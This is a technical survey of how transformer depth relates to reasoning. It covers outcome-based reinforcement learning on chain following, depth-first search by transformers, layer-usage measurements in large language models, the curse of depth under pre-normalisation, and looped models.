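Reinforcement learning can lead a model to write out its steps even when the reward depends only on the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies when this works. The input lists the edges of two separate chains of n vertices, in any order, followed by a starting vertex. The model writes one vertex after another until it reaches the end of a chain, and it is rewarded if that chain contains the starting vertex. Unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this task in a single pass for every n.

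Before training, the model is slightly biased toward moving forward along the chain, but it sometimes jumps to an unrelated vertex. After such a jump, it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If each step has a 10% chance of a jump, a model that starts three steps from the end reaches it without a jump at most 73% of the time, and one that starts 50 steps away does so at most 0.5% of the time. A small improvement in the model's steps therefore affects the reward noticeably only when the model starts near the end.

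Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on whether training includes such easy examples. If a constant share of the examples start within a fixed distance of the end, the model learns, in time proportional to n², to follow the chain step by step from any starting point. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of n away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time exponential in n. As with parity, the gradient is correct but too small to be useful.

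The proof covers a one-layer transformer with no softmax in its attention, trained with exact gradients. Only the attention scores change during training, and the easy-example theorem excludes examples of intermediate difficulty. In experiments, the main results held without most of these simplifications.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion weights, to solve systems of arithmetic equations. They tested it on problems of difficulty 15.

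| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained on problems up to difficulty 10 did far better than the one trained on exactly the kind of problem in the test. Training only on very easy problems didn't work either. Hard problems can also hurt single-pass training, as Ye and colleagues found with graphs whose paths were too long for their transformers. The right mixture therefore depends on which problems the model can already solve some of the time.

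### Learning to search a graph

In a graph with branches and dead ends, a model also has to track which vertices it has visited and when to go back. Ma and Sojoudi studied depth-first search, which moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise goes back a step. The input lists each edge as three tokens (its source, its target and a marker), and the model outputs the search one vertex at a time.

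To search a dense graph with N vertices, a one-layer transformer needs a size of order N², where size is the number of heads times the vector length times the bits per number. With two layers, order N·log N is enough. The first layer copies each edge's source to the position of its target, so the second can look up every edge leaving the current vertex. One head in the second layer gives a high score to unvisited neighbours, and another gives a lower score to the vertex the search came from.

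Additional layers provide the look-ahead described earlier, which reaches 1 + 2^(k − 3) edges with k layers. The second layer collects the vertices one edge away, and each of the next k − 3 layers doubles that distance. The last layer selects an unvisited neighbour from which the goal is within 2^(k − 3) edges. If no such neighbour exists, the model continues with ordinary depth-first search. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the model finds a shortest path or needs exponentially fewer moves.

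Ma and Sojoudi also proved that gradient training finds the two-layer method when the first layer is fixed and only the attention scores of the second are trained, from a suitable starting point. The training data consist of a single search pattern under every possible relabelling of the vertices, with the correct next move given at each step. The trained model still generalises to every directed graph with the same number of vertices. The score for moving forward grows twice as fast as the score for going back, so the model learns to turn back only at dead ends.

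They checked this numerically on 64,325 search states from 300 random 16-vertex graphs. After the equivalent of about 800 training steps, the model chose correctly in every state except some where the current vertex also had an edge back to the vertex it was reached from. Those states took about 400,000 steps. The analysis of training doesn't cover the deeper models, so the exponential growth in look-ahead is still only a result about expressivity.

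### How far the failures depend on the training method

Each row of the table compares a less successful and a more successful way of training on the same kind of target. The more successful method provides a useful signal before the model can solve the whole task.

| Target | Little or no useful signal | Useful signal |
|---|---|---|
| Cantor set | negative examples only in the finest gaps | negative examples at every level |
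| parity of a long string | only the final answer | the running parity after each bit |
| composing k permutations | only the final answer | one permutation, then two, then four |
| following a chain | only distant starting points | some starting points near the end |

The failures in the middle column also depend on the training algorithm. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, can learn the parity of an unknown subset in polynomial time. This requires small enough batches and carefully designed starting weights that don't depend on the subset.

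This is possible because each labelled example gives one exact equation for the subset, which averaging over the whole distribution hides. Slightly more than d random examples are usually enough to solve for all the relevant bits. With batches of one example and suitable starting weights, stochastic gradient descent can simulate any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Malach and colleagues therefore expect any general proof that this method fails to rely on unproved assumptions, such as those used in cryptography. Ordinary random starting weights don't contain such an algorithm, and standard training achieved little without one in the experiments on 30-bit parity.

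## How much of their depth large language models use

Nobody knows which function a pretrained language model should compute, so researchers can't check whether training found a deep solution. Instead, they measure what each layer does. Each position has a vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds an update to it. In most current models, a layer computes its update from a copy of the stream rescaled to a standard size, then adds the update to the original stream. This arrangement is called pre-normalisation.

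Most measurements suggest that the later layers mainly refine a prediction the earlier layers have formed. Researchers disagree about how much of this depth is unused.

### Similarity between layers

The simplest measure of how much a layer does is the angle between the residual stream before and after it. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, scale this angle so that 0 means the same direction and 1 means the opposite. It is below 0.2 for nearly half of the layers in Qwen3-8B, which they take as a sign that these layers do little.

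But a growing sum changes direction slowly even if every layer adds something new. Suppose the stream starts at zero and all updates have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. After l layers the stream has length √l, so the next update turns it by an angle whose tangent is 1/√l. The measure falls to 0.196 at the third layer and 0.07 at the nineteenth.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, make the same point with a score that equals L if the states after L layers are unrelated and 1 if they are all alike. For uncorrelated updates of equal size, the score is

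2L/(L + 1),

which is below 2 at any depth. Of sixteen language models with up to 64 layers, fifteen scored 20–44% below this value, mostly because their updates were correlated. A score of 1.2 for a 32-layer model therefore doesn't mean that it uses only one or two layers.

Accumulation is only part of the explanation. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that the average angle in the middle layers of the Pythia models falls roughly as 1/L, faster than the 1/√L that right-angled updates of equal length would produce. They also fitted the losses of about 200 training runs from the Chinchilla study of model scaling. The part of the loss that depends on depth was proportional to 1/L^(1.2 ± 0.3), so doubling the number of layers roughly halves it.

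They attribute this to averaging. If many layers make similar corrections with independent errors, the errors partly cancel, and adding layers cancels more of the error. Averaging would be a much weaker use of depth than having each layer build on the previous layer's result. But the fit describes average loss over ordinary text, which would hardly change if the model built up a result over many steps for only a small share of tokens.

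### Skipping layers

Removing a layer tests whether other layers depend on it. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights and Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion. Most of their main results come from running the 70-billion-weight model on ten grade-school mathematics problems. In that model, the layers' updates relative to the size of the residual stream shrink sharply around the middle of the network and grow again only in the last few layers.

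Let u be the normal update of some later layer and u′ its update when the model skips an earlier layer. The measure of dependence is

‖u − u′‖ / ‖u‖.

Csordás and colleagues measured how much skipping a layer changed the updates made by later layers, taking the maximum over tokens and problems to catch dependences that matter only occasionally. Layers in the second half had little effect on each other's updates, though skipping one changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping an early layer. When a layer was skipped only at earlier positions and the effect was measured at later ones, skipping one in the second half had little effect. So the late layers help predict the next token but compute little that later positions reuse.

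They also applied the model's output step directly to the stream after each layer, a method called the logit lens. The resulting predictions started to converge on the final ones at about the same point in the network. Qwen 3 32B did not fully fit this pattern, because its early layers worked largely independently until about layer 40, where a single layer gathered most of the information from earlier tokens.

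Researchers compared a shallow and a deep model by training a separate linear map from each layer of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computation over more layers. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and if the deeper model computed something small but important that the shallower one did not, the maps' error might barely increase. Across 132 open models, depth strongly predicted benchmark scores, even after accounting for width.

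An average over many inputs can hide what a layer does. If removing a layer raises the loss by 5 on one token in a thousand and has no effect on the rest, the average rises by only 0.005. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Andrey Gromov and others, who removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but harmed its performance on mathematics. A large effect from removing a layer is also hard to interpret, because the remaining layers never trained without it.

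### Whether harder problems use more layers

A model might use its late layers only for hard problems. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested this with synthetic family stories. If a story says that Ann has a son Ben and Ben has a sister Cara, inferring that Cara is Ann's daughter takes two hops. The stories required two to ten hops and the answer was a single token, so the model had to do all the computation while processing the story.

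In some of the larger pretrained models, the logit lens showed correct answers to short stories several layers before correct answers to long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. To trace where information about a relation goes, the researchers changed one relation in a story, then restored the original stream at a single position and layer to see whether the original answer came back. In longer stories, the information generally left its original position at an earlier layer, leaving the model more layers to combine it with the rest.

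The effect was clearer after training on the task. GPT-2 and Pythia models trained by updating all their weights used more layers for longer stories, but did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops and lost their general language ability. Models trained by updating only their attention weights, through small added matrices, handled the longer stories and kept their language ability, but the number of layers they used varied less with story length. The need to model all kinds of text may therefore limit how many layers a model can devote to one task.

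Earlier studies found no such adaptation. Using 20 examples per level, Csordás and colleagues found that the average position of the influential layers stayed flat as mathematics problems got harder and as questions required more hops. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the layer at which updates stop opposing the stream and start reinforcing it. In the 64-layer Qwen 2.5 32B, this was layer 43 on everyday language questions and layer 46 on both grade-school and competition mathematics. In a version trained to write long chains of thought, it was layer 42 on everyday language questions and grade-school mathematics, and layer 46 on competition mathematics.

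Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. One 28-layer model used 20 layers on the language questions, 1 on grade-school problems and 24 on competition problems, according to a measure based on the logit lens. Curth and colleagues suspect that averaging over many answer tokens hid real differences.

A flat result doesn't rule out composition either. With the pointer doubling described earlier, two hops take one round and ten hops take four, so an efficient model might need only a few more layers for the ten-hop question.

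Training may also do little to make a model use its depth. If the model can write out its steps, each pass has to compute only one of them. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, and all of them used more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger when the training objective didn't include predicting the questions, whose wording and numbers are largely unpredictable. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on the same kind of data had only a marginal effect.

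### The curse of depth

Sun and colleagues blame pre-normalisation for weak late layers, a problem they call the curse of depth. A layer turns x into x + f(LN(x)), where LN is the normalisation, so its derivative is

I + (derivative of f) × (derivative of LN).

Layer normalization (LN) divides its input x by the standard deviation σ of x, so its derivative is proportional to 1/σ. Each layer adds its update to the residual stream, so σ grows with depth. This shrinks the second term of the layer's derivative, and the layer approaches the identity function. Training could compensate with larger weights in the late layers, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages this.

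According to the theory, the variance σ² grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If it grows at the exponential limit, the bound on how strongly the first layer's input affects the output stays below a constant, no matter how many layers follow. But in the formula behind these bounds, σ² increases by only about σ at each layer, so it grows roughly as the square of the layer number. The relative effect of layer l then falls roughly as 1/l, so late layers have less effect but still contribute.

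Experiments support the idea that where a model normalises affects how much it uses its deep layers. Sun and colleagues trained two models with 130 million weights that differed only in whether they normalised before or after adding the update. In the model that normalised before, removing a single layer after the first usually did almost no harm. In the other, the deep layers mattered more than the early ones, but larger models of this kind failed to train.

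Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the normalised input of layer l by √l. In a small model, it reduced the variance at the last layer from as much as 175 to about 25. In a model with one billion weights, it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 17.02 to 15.71. In a model with seven billion weights, it lowered the loss from 2.69 to 2.50, but that model trained on only about three tokens per weight, so the gain may not carry over to full training.

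Later tests weaken the case that LayerNorm Scaling makes late layers useful. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it did not improve depth use, but that adding layers gradually during training did. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while standard ones improved up to 256 and got worse at 512. The problem that the scaling is meant to fix does seem real. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that, at a fixed width, deeper models had higher variance at the last layer and used their layers less effectively.

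### Depth and width at equal size

Adding layers at a fixed width also adds weights, so a fair test of depth has to make the model narrower as it gets deeper. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023) shrank the feedforward blocks to compensate for the added layers. After fine-tuning, deeper models were generally better at interpreting new combinations of familiar words and structures, but most of the benefit came from adding the first few layers.

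*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten architectures at about 400 million weights, with the learning rate tuned for each. Two of them change how layers pass on their results. Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several that the layers mix, and full attention residuals let each layer draw selectively on the outputs of all earlier layers. The last two columns of the table cover pairs of layers in the last three-quarters of the 32-layer models. The first of these columns gives the share of pairs in which skipping the earlier layer strongly changed the later one's update, and the second gives the share in which swapping the two layers clearly changed the loss.

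| Architecture | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Strong dependence | Sensitive to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

The standard model got slightly worse as it became deeper and narrower, while the other two kept improving up to 70 layers. The standard model's result conflicts with the curve Levine and colleagues fitted in 2020, which puts the best shape for this size at about 32 layers of width 900. However, the losses differ by less than 1%, and architectures and training methods have changed since 2020.

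These results suggest that weak late layers come partly from the architecture, not from a general limit on what extra layers can do. At 1.6 billion weights, models with attention residuals still improved with depth, but those with hyper-connections no longer clearly did, perhaps because they needed finer tuning. At equal model size, going from 16 to 70 layers raised the computation needed to read a 4,096-token prompt by almost half and more than doubled the memory for keys and values.

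### Looped language models

Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, add depth without adding weights. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the value of this in 116 training runs. Every model performed 20 layers of computation, but some did so by running a shorter block two, four or eight times. They fitted the loss as if a looped model had

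N_once + r^φ × N_rec

weights, where N_once counts the weights it uses once, N_rec those in the block and r the number of loops. If φ were 1, looping would be as good as having separate layers, and if φ were 0, it would add nothing.

The fitted value of φ was 0.46, so running a block four times is equivalent to having about 1.9 separate blocks. For example, a looped model with 410 million weights matched an ordinary one with 580 million but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. Hyper-connections between loops raised φ to 0.65. Computing gradients through only the last few loops, a common way to save memory, lowered it to 0.38. *Parcae* (2026) also found that models with many loops did worse than models with eight when gradients passed through only four loops on average. Part of the disadvantage of looping therefore comes from how the models are trained.

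Loss may also understate the value of extra depth. Schwethelm and colleagues cite comparisons at equal compute in which looped models were worse than ordinary models at predicting text and recalling facts but matched or beat them on reasoning tests. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) extends the approach to models that use only some of their weights for each token and treats the gain from looping as bounded.

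### Relation to the circuit bounds

None of these measurements tests the TC0 ceiling, which concerns growing input length rather than the number of layers a model uses. A test would have to give models longer and longer instances of a problem believed to lie outside TC0 and show that they failed because they had too few layers, not because of how they were trained.

Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments on permutations come closest to showing the depth ceiling, because the input length their transformers could handle grew with the number of layers, but those were small models trained only for that task. The longest family stories have 15 hops, which take four rounds if a model combines relations in pairs. The pretrained models tested on those stories had between 12 and 48 layers, so their errors are not evidence of the ceiling.
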